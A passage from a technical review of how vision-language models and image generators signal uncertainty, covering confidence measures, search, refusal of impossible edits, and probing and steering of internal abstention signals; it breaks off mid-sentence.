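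The comparison favours token probability and agreement, because Ding and colleagues fitted thresholds for these on separate questions with known answers but took the verbal judgements at face value. When they had the models give a number in the second turn and fitted a threshold for it too, alignment on Dyn-VQA rose from 20–33% to 60–80%. So some of the apparent weakness of self-judgement comes from where the model's threshold between "sure" and "unsure" lies.

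A model can also score high on alignment without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. When LLaVA was told in a prompt that its answer seemed wrong, it rejected every answer. Rejecting every answer scored 90.0% on Dyn-VQA, where LLaVA was nearly always wrong, while agreement among samples scored 89.8%. Rejecting every answer was also slightly ahead on MMMU Pro. Agreement was clearly better only on Visual7W, where it scored 70.8% compared with 58.0%.

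AUROC does not reward rejecting every answer. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROC for five VLMs on A-OKVQA, a set of open questions that combine a picture with everyday knowledge. Semantic entropy scored between 0.62 and 0.78, stated confidence between 0.58 and 0.70, and average token probability between 0.51 and 0.63. Semantic entropy beat stated confidence on every model.

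Ferdous got much better results from token probability, with AUROCs of 0.91 or more for Qwen2-VL-2B in most conditions. The task was to pick the right name from four options for each of 100 food photographs, either clean or damaged in one of six ways. Many of these figures are based on very few mistakes. The model was 99% accurate on the clean photographs, so the AUROC of 0.92 compares the right answers with a single wrong one. Strong glare is a better test because it caused about 13 mistakes. Token probability scored 0.91 in that condition, and stated confidence scored 0.69. Fixed options leave little room for alternative wordings, which may explain why token probability worked better here than on open questions.

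*VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these signals can identify flawed inputs, using photographs and questions from blind people. For Qwen2.5-VL, semantic entropy separated poor photographs from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.85. The probability of the whole answer did almost as well, at 0.84, with a fraction of the computation.

Wang and colleagues also found that for Gemma 4 12B, answer length alone scored 0.87, while semantic entropy scored 0.77. Gemma refused to answer on 71% of the poor photographs, and a refusal usually differs in length from a short answer. After they controlled for length, the best sampling-based signal reached only 0.67. An uncertainty score can therefore look good largely because it detects refusals, which readers can already see in the text.

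### What stated confidence responds to

In Ferdous's tests, Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions, including one in which it was right only 22% of the time. Larger models can do better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave leading language models 200 multiple-choice questions without images, and two of them had better Brier scores than the human tester. However, that comparison relies on only one person, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

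Stated confidence can also shift for irrelevant reasons. Ding and colleagues printed questions from Dyn-VQA at the bottom of the image instead of supplying them as text. The share of answers that Qwen2.5-VL called uncertain dropped from 78% to 46%, while its accuracy rose only from 18.5% to 22.3%. For DeepSeek-VL2, the uncertain share dropped from 79% to 23%.

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model's stated confidence depends on the reasoning that precedes it. Qwen3-VL-4B described the image, reasoned, answered and then rated its confidence from 0 to 10. Before it gave the rating, the researchers hid some or all of this text from the model. Confidence fell modestly as they hid up to three quarters of the text, but rose again when they hid everything.

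They also measured confidence just before and just after phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck". In 78.5% of cases it changed by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Confidence need not fall every time, since a recheck may lead to a better answer, but it showed no systematic decrease.

A model can be well calibrated by learning how often it succeeds on each kind of question, without checking the specific answer it gives. One model trained for calibration had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.081, yet its confidence was slightly higher when it could not access its own reasoning.

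### The same mistake ten times

Ta and colleagues describe a picture of a bag that a VLM wrongly calls a "pouch". The model also answers "pouch" in ten further samples, so agreement is 100% and semantic entropy is zero, just as they could be for a correct answer. Token probability is unlikely to help, because ten identical random draws usually mean the model gave that answer a very high probability. Repeated sampling can only reveal uncertainty that is already present in those probabilities.

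This failure is a particular danger with images. The language model works from the vectors it receives, and if these clearly indicate the wrong object, the later steps may produce no sign of uncertainty. Among questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered wrongly, Ta and colleagues found high semantic entropy only where the internal representation of the image was indefinite.

Poor light had a similar effect in Ferdous's experiment. Under severe underexposure, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but its average token probability dropped by less than 0.06. The AUROC was 0.62, with a margin of error that included chance. Ferdous recommends checking image quality separately before the photograph reaches the model, which is sensible because no threshold on either signal would have detected the problem.

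A model's confidence can rise when the evidence is removed. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that MedGemma, a medical VLM, had a confidence of 57 in its chosen answer when given the mammogram and 95 when given a blank image or no image. This may be because a real scan contains conflicting details, whereas without one the model gives its default answer.

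This does not happen in every task. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), the questions asked whether an object was present, and the right answer was always yes. Removing the image brought the average probability of "yes" close to the point where the model would switch to "no".

### Disturbing the picture

To expose repeated mistakes, Ta and colleagues add a little random noise to the image ten times and sample one answer from each noisy copy, without changing the question. In the bag example, the answers then include "pouch", "bag" and "pocket". The method groups them by meaning and computes

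U = Σ q_k × q_j × d(k, j)

over all pairs of different groups k and j, where d is the distance in meaning between a typical answer from each. With this formula, a split between "violin" and "viola" counts for less than one between "violin" and "drum".

On A-OKVQA, this raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5-VL from 0.702 with ordinary semantic entropy to 0.783. On VILP, whose pictures contradict what the wording of the question suggests, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.650 for Qwen2.5-VL, but only from 0.660 to 0.665 for Gemma 3.

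Ta and colleagues argue that the method detects visual ambiguity and not just instability under noise, but their control only partly supports this. When they added noise only outside the objects relevant to the question, the AUROC was 0.752, compared with 0.711 for the same formula without noise, so more than half of the improvement from adding noise remained.

Ding and colleagues had tried a similar remedy because Qwen2.5-VL often repeated the same wrong answer. Adding slight noise to the images raised the alignment of its agreement signal on Dyn-VQA from 54% to 73%, and including answers from the other two models raised it to 82%. Noise barely helped the other models because their wrong answers already varied.

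Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurs only the region that the question asks about. Software finds the object named in the question, and a formula compares the probabilities of the next token before and after blurring:

sensitivity = Σ p(y | image) × ln [p(y | image) ÷ p(y | blurred image)]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens y, and zero means that blurring changed nothing. Depending on the model and benchmark, the value was below 0.05 on 40% to 97% of questions. The models may still have used the picture on some of those questions, since a blurred dog may still be recognisable as a dog. When Zhang blurred the whole image for Qwen3-VL, the value was below 0.05 for only 6% of answers.

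Zhang's measure varied widely in how well it detected mistakes. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, it reached an AUROC of 0.87 on science questions and 0.85 on mathematics, but on only 46 and 34 questions respectively. On simpler visual tests it mostly scored between 0.45 and 0.60, and for LLaVA-1.5 on mathematics it scored 0.29, below the 0.5 expected from chance. Across 18 combinations of model and simpler visual test, ordinary token probability was the best signal in ten. Zhang's measure is more useful as an addition to token probability, because some wrong answers had a probability above 99% and barely changed under the blur, and no probability threshold would have caught them.

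*VAUQ* (2026) combines the two ideas in one score. It takes the answer's entropy and subtracts a weighted term for how much that entropy rises when the key region is masked. In Wang and colleagues' independent test on Qwen2.5-VL, this score detected poor photographs with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.78 for entropy alone.

*Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) measured how much the confidence of InstructBLIP, an older VLM, fell when part of an image was masked. Masking the relevant part lowered confidence much more than masking a random patch of the same size, but the size of the drop separated answerable from unanswerable questions only about as well as chance (AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.53). An answer can depend heavily on an image that does not settle the question, as when someone guesses a stranger's age from a photograph.

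### Does a threshold still work with less evidence?

Ortiz's video experiment also tested whether a confidence threshold chosen under good conditions still controls errors under worse ones. With up to 18 frames per video, a threshold of 0.71 on Gemini 2.0 Flash's stated confidence kept the error rate to 9.4%. With six frames, the same threshold kept it to 9.3%. The system kept the error rate steady by answering fewer questions, 53.7% instead of 63.7%.

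Ortiz nevertheless concludes that the model does not recognise when its evidence is insufficient, and the results by question type give this some support. On questions about causes and the order of events, the system became more cautious and its answers became more accurate. On descriptive questions, it still answered 81 out of 100, and wrong answers rose from six to eleven. The numbers are small, but they show how a stable average can hide a threshold that no longer works for one type of question.

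The probabilities of the answer options were no better a guide to accuracy. Ortiz divided the probability of each letter from A to E by the total for all five and took the highest. With fewer frames, the average of this figure rose slightly, from 0.870 to 0.876, while accuracy fell from 82.4% to 81.3%. Stated confidence at least fell along with accuracy. In the much smaller model that Ferdous tested, severe underexposure slightly lowered both token probability and stated confidence, and token probability fell about twice as much.

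Stated confidence gives only coarse control, however, because the model used just a few round numbers. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.63 to 0.71 cut the share of questions answered from 87.7% to 63.7%, but raising it further to 0.83 changed almost nothing. An operator who wanted the model to answer 75% of the questions could not have achieved that with a threshold alone.

### When to look something up

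If the image is clear but the model lacks a fact, searching for it may be better than abstaining. In *Detecting Knowledge Boundary of Vision Large Language Models by Sampling-Based Inference*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used repeated answers to train a model to decide when to search. They sampled 30 answers to each training question from Qwen-VL-7B-Chat, and a language model compared each one with the correct answer and graded it from 1 to 5. A low average grade marked the question as outside Qwen's knowledge.

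They then fine-tuned a VLM to predict this from the image and question alone. One version outputs yes or no, and the other outputs a score, which lets the operator change the threshold later. The training set covers about 340,000 questions, which implies some ten million sampled answers, but a new question needs only one quick prediction.

On a mixture of six datasets, Qwen-VL scored 34.4 out of 100 without searching and 38.6 when it always searched. The version with an adjustable threshold scored 39.9 and searched for 49% of the questions. When asked whether it needed to search, Qwen-VL searched for 13% of the questions and scored 35.0. The larger Qwen-VL-Max scored 51.1 when it followed the trained model's decisions about when to search, and 49.3 when it always searched. On a second measure, based on word overlap with the correct answer, always searching was slightly better for the original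 model.

Much of this success comes from recognising which types of question tend to need outside knowledge. Searching hurts performance on picture captioning, and the trained model never searched on that task. On everyday questions that VLMs find hard, it searched 61.7% of the time and scored 36.8. Searching on a random 61.7% of the same questions would have given an expected score of 36.6, judging by the published results for never and always searching. Within this set, then, the model was hardly better than chance at picking the questions where a search would help.

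## How can an image generator show that it does not know?

A text-to-image model outputs only an image, so any sign of uncertainty has to come from outside the picture. One method estimates it by having a vision-language model (VLM) describe the picture and comparing the description with the prompt. This works well with some VLMs and badly with others. Newer systems can search for information they lack, and a few experimental ones can refuse. There is little evidence that any released generator shows users when it is uncertain what something looks like.

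### A finished picture of something unfamiliar

An image generator asked for the mascot of the 2025 Osaka Expo may produce a polished but invented character. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces this to training, in which generators always produce an image and never learn to report that they lack the knowledge.

Wang and colleagues tested nine generators on two sets of prompts, with an automated judge scoring each picture from 0 to 100. On 100 prompts that need no outside knowledge, most generators scored roughly 60 to 75. On 651 prompts that need it, such as those about recent events, game characters or historical armour, the open models scored 22 to 28. The commercial GPT-Image-2 lost 0.1 points, and Nano Banana Pro fell from 75.0 to 65.3. They attribute these smaller losses to built-in search.

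The gap probably overstates the effect of missing knowledge. The 100 easy prompts are ones on which generators already did well, and some of the hard ones ask for diagrams full of text, which open models draw badly regardless of their knowledge of the subject. But there is also a gap within the hard set, where the open model Flux.2-Klein-9B scored 48.6 for physical plausibility and only 16.9 for resemblance to reference pictures of the subject. *KnowVis* (2026) similarly notes that a picture can be attractive and follow the literal prompt yet be factually wrong.

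### Why variety is a poor sign of ignorance

Agreement among repeated answers is a good sign when a VLM answers questions, but it works poorly for generated pictures. *Draw and Tell* (2026) points out that a short prompt leaves the generator to choose a setting, a style and a composition, and that an abstract word leaves even the meaning open. Ten pictures of a chair may differ only because the prompt did not mention the room. *MAR-MAER* (2026) treats variety as a merit. For prompts such as "freedom", its human raters judged whether five pictures differed in meaningful ways.

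Franchi and colleagues tested whether variety signals uncertainty by generating two pictures per prompt and measuring how different they looked. They expected prompts describing microscope images to be unfamiliar to the generators. One perceptual measure of difference had an average AUROC of 0.24 for distinguishing these prompts from ordinary ones, where chance is 0.5. This suggests that the two pictures were usually more alike for the unfamiliar prompts, perhaps because images of stained cells tend to look similar.

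### Two ways a prompt can cause uncertainty

Franchi and colleagues call uncertainty about a prompt epistemic when the model lacks a concept the prompt names, and aleatoric when the prompt allows pictures with different contents. "An image of a dog" causes aleatoric uncertainty even in a model that has seen millions of dogs, because it leaves the breed and the place open. The Osaka mascot causes epistemic uncertainty in a model that has never seen it, and "the mascot on holiday" causes both kinds. A user can clarify a vague prompt by adding words, but a model that has never seen the mascot probably needs a reference picture.

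### Describe the picture, then compare

Franchi and colleagues' method, PUNC, starts by generating one picture from the prompt. A VLM then describes the picture, and a formula compares the description with the prompt. Ideally, the comparison would count concepts:

recall = concepts in both ÷ concepts in the prompt

precision = concepts in both ÷ concepts in the description

Low recall means the picture lacks something the user asked for, and is taken as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Low precision means the picture contains things the user did not mention, and is taken as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty. The examples in this table are invented.

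| Prompt | Description of the picture | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quokka on a red bicycle | A quokka on a red bicycle | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| A quokka on a red bicycle | A squirrel on a red bicycle | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| A bicycle | A red bicycle by a canal at sunset | 1/1 | 1/4 |

Precision and recall do not separate the causes cleanly, because the unwanted squirrel lowers both. Low recall does not prove ignorance either, since a generator may leave out an object that it can draw well when asked for that object alone.

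Software cannot count concepts directly, so PUNC uses existing measures of text similarity. ROUGE counts shared words or word sequences. BERTScore compares vectors that represent the words, so "bike" can partly match "bicycle".

### How well the comparison works

Franchi and colleagues tested four generators, all older than today's leading systems. The ordinary prompts were detailed descriptions of images from ImageNet, a standard photo collection. The unfamiliar prompts described microscope images, satellite images and textures, which are rare in a large dataset used to train many generators. The table gives the AUROC for separating unfamiliar from ordinary prompts by recall, averaged over the generators. Recall here is the ROUGE version based on the longest shared word sequence.

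| Unfamiliar prompts | Described by Molmo | Described by LLaVA-NeXT | Described by Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope images | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Satellite images | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Textures | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

With Molmo, the method worked well on microscope and satellite prompts. The best of the older methods, which compare images with each other, scored 0.66 on microscope prompts, 0.85 on satellite prompts and 0.73 on textures. Some of the older methods also need far more computation.

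Franchi and colleagues suspect that the generators may have seen textures in training. If so, the test is weaker, because it labels prompts as unfamiliar by subject without checking what each generator knows. Different language models also wrote the ordinary and the unfamiliar prompts, so part of the separation may come from writing style.

For vague prompts such as "An image of" followed by the name of an object, ROUGE precision had an AUROC of almost exactly 1, while BERTScore precision with Molmo had only 0.59. Counting the words in the prompt would probably have worked as well as ROUGE, because a description several sentences long always contains many words that a very short prompt lacks. On prompts with spelling and grammar mistakes, BERTScore did better, with 0.74 against 0.34 for ROUGE. The better measure therefore depends on the kind of prompt, which a deployed system would not know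 in advance.

### The describing model has blind spots too

Replacing Molmo with Llama 3.2 Vision lowered the microscope result from 0.91 to about chance, although the generators were the same. The score therefore depends on what the describing model can detect in an image and how it words its descriptions, as well as on the generator's knowledge.

Franchi and colleagues also tested Molmo on web photographs of political leaders. It recognised Joe Biden every time, but Japan's former prime minister Fumio Kishida only 33% of the time, so the method could easily count a faithful portrait of Kishida as a failure. It could also count a poor likeness as a success. When they asked Molmo whether Kishida appeared in pictures that the generator PixArt-Σ had made of him, it apparently answered yes for 62%, although they use Kishida as an example of a person PixArt-Σ has not learned to depict. Either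 PixArt-Σ had learned to depict him better than they assumed, or Molmo answers yes too readily when a question contains a name.

A describing model that was not trained on images of the Osaka mascot cannot detect that a generator has drawn the wrong one. *EMoE* (2025) estimates uncertainty without a describing model by measuring disagreement among sub-networks inside the generator.

### Warnings, questions and searches

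The simplest way to use an uncertainty signal is to show a warning next to the picture, for example that the real mascot may look different. A warning about missing objects could appear before the picture is finished. *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a network that predicts during generation whether the finished picture will lack a requested object. On prompts with four objects, the system raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's chance of an accurate picture by 7.85%.

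A clarifying question suits a vague prompt better. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (2024) describes an agent that keeps a graph of the objects, attributes and relations the user may want, with a probability for each, and updates the graph after each of the user's replies. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), a model decides whether to ask another question, then fills the remaining gaps with the most likely choices.

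*Lens* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It instructs the component that rewrites the user's prompt "Do not ask questions" and allows it to add reasonable details. That may be the better choice for a quick sketch, since questions take up the user's time. Asking users what they want also won't give a model the missing knowledge of what the mascot looks like.

An image generator can show that it does not know something by searching for reference pictures. *ImageRAG* (2025) retrieves references for concepts that a generator draws badly. *IA-T2I* (2025) first determines whether a reference is needed, using either the prompt alone or a first attempt at the picture. It then checks the new picture and can try again with another reference.

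Searching every time does harm, as Wang and colleagues found with the generator Qwen-Image-2:

| Prompts | No search | Search for every suspected gap | Selective search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need no outside knowledge | 70.7 | 60.4 | 76.5 |
| Benefit from reference pictures | 37.2 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| Benefit from written facts | 22.9 | 32.1 | 34.1 |

An unnecessary reference can override what the generator already draws correctly, or lead it to copy the reference's style and background. The selective version had an advantage in this comparison because it made pictures with and without the search results and kept the better one, so its scores do not show that a system can predict when it needs search results.

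Wang and colleagues define a generator's knowledge boundary by the benefit of searching. A fact lies outside the boundary if

average of (quality with search − quality without search) ≥ ε

where ε is a small fixed margin. This is a practical rule for deciding when to search, but it does not quite measure what a generator knows. If the web has no usable picture of an obscure festival costume, searching brings no benefit, and the rule puts the costume inside the boundary even though the generator cannot draw it.

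The boundary also moves as the generator improves. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the generator first, using search results. They then ran the searching model with the improved generator and trained it on its more successful attempts.

### Refusing to draw

A unified multimodal model can read images, generate them and write text, so it could explain that a request is impossible instead of generating an image. In *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight such models on 1,050 pairs of image-editing requests, with one possible and one impossible request in each pair. One impossible request was to dry out the third pond from the left in a picture with only one pond.

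When models were given no hint that they could refuse, none refused more than 1.7% of the impossible requests. Shi and colleagues read the reasoning of five models and found that each went ahead without mentioning the problem in at least 96.8% of its responses. Some responses described ponds that were not there, while others changed the task to drying the only pond.

Reminding BAGEL, an open model, that it was allowed to refuse raised its refusal rate from zero to 55.0%, but it then also refused 28.9% of the edits that were possible. Some models' interfaces always produce an image, so Shi and colleagues gave credit for a written refusal even if an image followed.

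Training on matched pairs of possible and impossible requests worked much better. After this training, a model based on BAGEL refused 93.0% of the impossible requests and only 0.8% of the possible ones. The model could have partly relied on wording to tell them apart, because in six of the seven categories the same two AI models wrote the impossible instructions for both training and testing, while the possible ones came from existing datasets. But it gave the correct reason in 91.8% of its responses to impossible requests, so it was not relying on wording alone.

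This still tests whether a model notices contradictions, not whether it recognises gaps in its knowledge. Shi and colleagues call a request possible if a valid picture exists, whether or not the model can make it. If a model declined because it had never seen the requested object, the test would therefore count that as a false refusal. Wang and colleagues' benchmark covers missing knowledge, but it scores only pictures, so a model gets no credit for declining.

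### Models that check their own pictures

According to *UniRect-CoT* (2026), unified models often understand images better than they generate them, so a model might catch mistakes by looking at its own picture. But in one example from *AlphaGRPO*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked BAGEL whether its picture of a hand holding scissors matched the prompt, and it approved the picture despite a misplaced shadow. When they told it that the picture contained mistakes, it found the shadow. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, since a model told that a picture contains mistakes may report some even if the picture is flawless.

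Asking a model specific questions about a picture may work better than asking for an overall score. Huang and colleagues compared two pictures made for a prompt about a tree partly hiding a bench. Only one picture got the arrangement right, but the vision-language model Qwen3-VL gave both the same overall score, 0.848. When they asked it whether the tree partly hid the bench, the probability of "yes" was 0.914 for the right picture and 0.592 for the wrong one. This is only one pair, and a threshold of 0.5 would have accepted both pictures.

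*Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a unified model to inspect its picture, write down what is wrong, and either revise the picture or stop. When it stops, the user gets the latest version, so the model still cannot withhold a bad picture. Self-checking also has the same limit as PUNC, because a model that never learned what the mascot looks like may approve one it made up.

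Search is becoming more common in released image generators. *Meta launches image generation model with coding, search capabilities* (Deutscher, 2026) reports one example from July 2026. Search can supply missing knowledge, but adding it does not ensure that users are told when it finds nothing useful. Benchmarks may also miss this problem. *An Extensive Benchmark for Single-round and Multi-round Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) leaves out ambiguous and impossible instructions because the correct output is hard to define.

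## Do models detect missing evidence without saying so?

Several open models have an internal signal that evidence is missing, even on questions they go on to answer. Researchers have read this signal from the models' hidden states and have changed how often the models abstain by altering those states. The signal can be strong within a single benchmark, but it carries over to other benchmarks much less reliably. It also concerns missing evidence, which is different from a missing fact.

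### Reading a hidden state and changing it

A hidden state is the vector that represents a token at a given layer of a language model. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these vectors. To train one, researchers run the unmodified model on questions they know to be answerable or unanswerable and record the hidden state just before the answer begins. They then look for a weighted sum of the vector's numbers that separates the two groups, and test the same weights on other questions.

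One way to get the weights is to subtract one group's average from the other's. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, averaging (1, 1) on answerable questions and (3, 1) on unanswerable ones. The direction between the averages is (1, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A new question with the hidden state (2.6, 5) lies 0.6 beyond the midpoint in that direction, so the probe labels it unanswerable. In general,

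score = (h − c) · d

where h is the hidden state, c is the midpoint and d is the direction, scaled to length one.

A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information correlated with the label, but later layers may not use it. That information may also be only an incidental difference between the two groups.

Steering tests whether the direction d affects behaviour. Researchers replace h with h + α · d as the model runs, where α sets the strength and sign of the change. In the example, α = −1 moves the first number from 2.6 to 1.6, which is on the answerable side. If the model now answers where it would have abstained, the direction can influence abstention. But the model may not rely on that direction without steering, and the direction may represent a general tendency to hedge.

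### One direction for answering and for judging

He and Chen computed the direction twice for the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, once when the model answered directly and once when it was prompted to judge whether each question was answerable. They used 1,226 training questions from VAD-R and checked the result on 326 others.

At layer 31 of the 3B model, hidden states from the judging prompt separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.92 along their own direction. Hidden states from direct answering reached 0.90 along the same direction, although that prompt did not mention answerability. For the 7B model, the corresponding figures at layer 22 were 0.95 and 0.94. Much the same information was therefore available under both prompts, yet the 3B model abstained on only 13.3% of the unanswerable test questions when prompted to answer directly.

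The 0.90 may be slightly too high, because layer 31 was also where a probe on direct answering did best on those 326 questions. A classifier trained on the scores the model gave to possible first tokens reached 0.91 on the 300 separate test questions, which suggests the effect of choosing the layer was small. Semantic entropy reached only 0.69 on the same questions, though it was not trained on labelled examples.

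VAD-R's filtering makes it unlikely that the probe relied on the wording or the photograph alone. But another Qwen model selected the unanswerable questions, so they may also be easy for a related model to separate from the answerable ones.

The classifier that reached 0.91 on VAD-R scored only 0.57 on TUBench and 0.56 on UNK-VQA, hardly better than guessing. Semantic entropy was also close to chance on both, so these benchmarks may be too hard for a 3B model. But a classifier that had learned a general sign of missing evidence should have done better.

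### From walls to tumbling dice

When Pramono and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same kind of TRAPSBench pair, the probes separated the cases perfectly from the first layer on. This was weak evidence because a probe could succeed by detecting the wall, so the researchers trained each probe on one kind of pair and tested it on another.

The table gives five of the twelve combinations for each of three open models. "Faulty question" and "unobservable detail" are the pairs that keep the complete video and change only the question.

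| Trained on | Tested on | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | LLaVA-Video-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | Early stop | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Early stop | Wall | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Wall | Faulty question | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Early stop | Unobservable detail | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Faulty question | Unobservable detail | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The third row is the most striking because its answerable and unanswerable test cases use the same video, so a probe that had only learned to detect walls could not have told them apart. This row also contains Qwen's best result, the 0.91 that Pramono and colleagues highlight.

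The probe might only have been predicting when the model was about to abstain. To rule this out, the test was repeated using only unanswerable cases that the model had answered anyway, each paired with its answerable twin. Qwen's score fell from 0.91 to 0.87, and its averages for the different kinds of transfer fell by at most 0.03. Gemma's fell by up to 0.11. The distinction between answerable and unanswerable cases was therefore present in many cases where the model's behaviour didn't show it.

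The absolute figures are too high, however, because Pramono and colleagues used the test set's labels to pick the best layer for each one. Two groups of inputs that differ in any consistent way will tend to separate along almost any direction, sometimes in the right order and sometimes in the wrong one. With 37 layers to choose from, at least one is likely to score well by chance, so the best layer should be compared with a baseline higher than 0.5. Qwen's best layer ranged from 2 to 36 depending on the combination. Different tasks may suit different depths, but chance would produce the same scatter. Choosing the layer on a third kind of pair would have given a fairer figure.

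Results from a fixed layer look much weaker. At layer 32, a simpler classifier that assigns each case to the nearer group average detected 89% of cases where a wall hid the outcome, 34% of those where an object left a tunnel, 18% of those where balls fell through pegs, and 7% of those where dice tumbled. A visible obstruction seems to leave a much clearer trace in the model than a video that ends too soon.

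### Pushing the model towards silence

In the steering experiment, Pramono and colleagues computed a direction from one kind of pair and applied it at a single layer while the model worked on another kind. Adding the direction should make the model abstain on answerable cases, and subtracting it should make the model abstain less on unanswerable ones. The table shows how often the models abstained before and after the strongest steering, averaged over eight combinations.

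| Model | Does the prompt allow "I don't know"? | Answerable cases, direction added | Unanswerable cases, direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | No | 0% → 1% | 10% → 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Yes | 11% → 54% | 67% → 32% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | No | 3% → 17% | 47% → 40% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Yes | 25% → 39% | 78% → 70% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | No | 13% → 50% | 41% → 35% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | Yes | 16% → 50% | 52% → 34% |

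Steering changed behaviour in all three models, which a probe alone could not have shown. In this form it is not a remedy, because it induced abstentions on answerable cases.

In Qwen, adding the direction had almost no effect unless the prompt allowed the model to say "I don't know". Pramono and colleagues conclude that the ordinary prompt blocks the signal on its way to the output. The direction itself hardly differed between the two prompts, which supports their conclusion. But Gemma showed only partial blocking and LLaVA showed none, so blocking isn't a general explanation of why VLMs fail to abstain.

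Qwen's results make it unlikely that the model abstains simply because a strong push in any direction disrupts it. Pushing it along the direction from the wall pairs raised abstention on answerable early-stop cases from 18% to 90%, but an equally strong push along the early-stop direction raised abstention on answerable wall cases only from 0% to 2%. The early-stop direction did raise abstention on early-stop cases, to 70%. The two directions were almost at right angles, so Qwen does not appear to have a single signal for all missing evidence. In LLaVA, both families of directions had similar effects, so a general tendency to hedge remains a plausible explanation.

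Pramono and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown that intervening on the direction is enough to change abstention, but not that natural abstention depends on it. Swapping hidden states between the two members of a matched pair would test this better, but they leave that to future work.

### Doubt that the answer leaves out

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can contain doubts that the answer omits. Pramono and colleagues studied three such models, taking about 100 cases for each in which the model had answered an unanswerable question. A language model judge found doubt about the visual evidence in 17% to 24% of the reasoning traces. Its labels for doubt agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample.

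The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL had the highest share, at 24%, against 20% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because reasoning had lowered Qwen's abstention rate and raised Gemini's, Pramono and colleagues conclude that Gemini abstained when uncertain and Qwen answered anyway. That may be right, but the samples contain only failures, so they do not show how often each model was uncertain and did abstain, which is needed to compare them.

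Dropped doubt also accounts for only a minority of the failures. At least three quarters of the traces contained none, so reading the reasoning would not have warned a user about most failures. Even fewer final answers (0% to 9%) admitted that the evidence was insufficient but still answered the question. That figure is probably too low, because the judge missed eight of the 13 cases that human annotators found.

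### Why answering wins in text models

A model can have an internal signal that a question is unanswerable and still answer it, because its tendency to answer is stronger. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traced how the two compete in ten language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using text-only questions. Some questions had no definitive answer, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary information.

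They compared the model's scores for possible first tokens:

Δ = highest score for a token that begins an ordinary answer − highest score for a token that begins an abstention

A positive Δ means the model leans towards answering. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of Δ matched what the model then did. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a Δ of 3.25 and answered.

Δ is useful because it can be broken down by model component. A model's final hidden state is the sum of the outputs of its attention heads, which move information between tokens, and its feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Each head and block therefore adds a positive or negative amount to Δ.

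To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each component a dial from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). They adjusted the dials to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to turn every dial up in one run and down in another. They classed components whose dials stayed up despite downward pressure as promoting commitment to an answer, and those whose dials stayed down despite upward pressure as promoting abstention. The two groups together made up a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

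The components that promote answering tend to come earlier in the network than those that promote abstention. By 60% to 70% of the way through, they outnumbered the abstention components by more than two to one in every model, and the numbers evened out only near the end. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that abstention acts as a late correction, which is often too weak to reverse the earlier push toward answering.

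Their interventions support part of this account. Switching off the abstention components changed 17.1% of decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% from answering to abstaining. However, switching off the commitment components also pushed models towards answering, changing 31.7% of decisions to answering and 3.4% to abstaining, so these components do not simply promote answering. Without them, Δ became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, which suggests that they help the model detect when an answer is justified.

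Moderately amplifying the abstention components cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised false abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. The models abstained more readily but were no better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

Reading the components worked much better than amplifying them. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to use the selected components' contributions to decide whether to answer or abstain. Averaged over the models, it decided correctly 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of Δ, and false abstentions fell to 12.7%. Using an equally large random set of other components gave only 69.4% accuracy. On two datasets it had not been trained on, the network was still more accurate than the sign of Δ for every model, by 6.9 points on average.

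These gains show that the models contain useful information that is lost when they add everything up, but not that the circuit is the only place to find it. HaMI, an existing detector that reads full hidden states, was right 79.2% of the time. None of these experiments used images, so whether VLMs have a similar circuit is an open question.

### Deciding before answering

If a model's final output loses the signal that evidence is missing, the model could be trained to output whether the question is answerable before anything else. Rep2Act, a method by He and Chen, does this with a special token, either A (answerable) or U (unanswerable).

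A small classifier reads the hidden states from several late layers and estimates the probability that the question is answerable. The VLM's own scores for the tokens A and U give another estimate. Rep2Act combines them:

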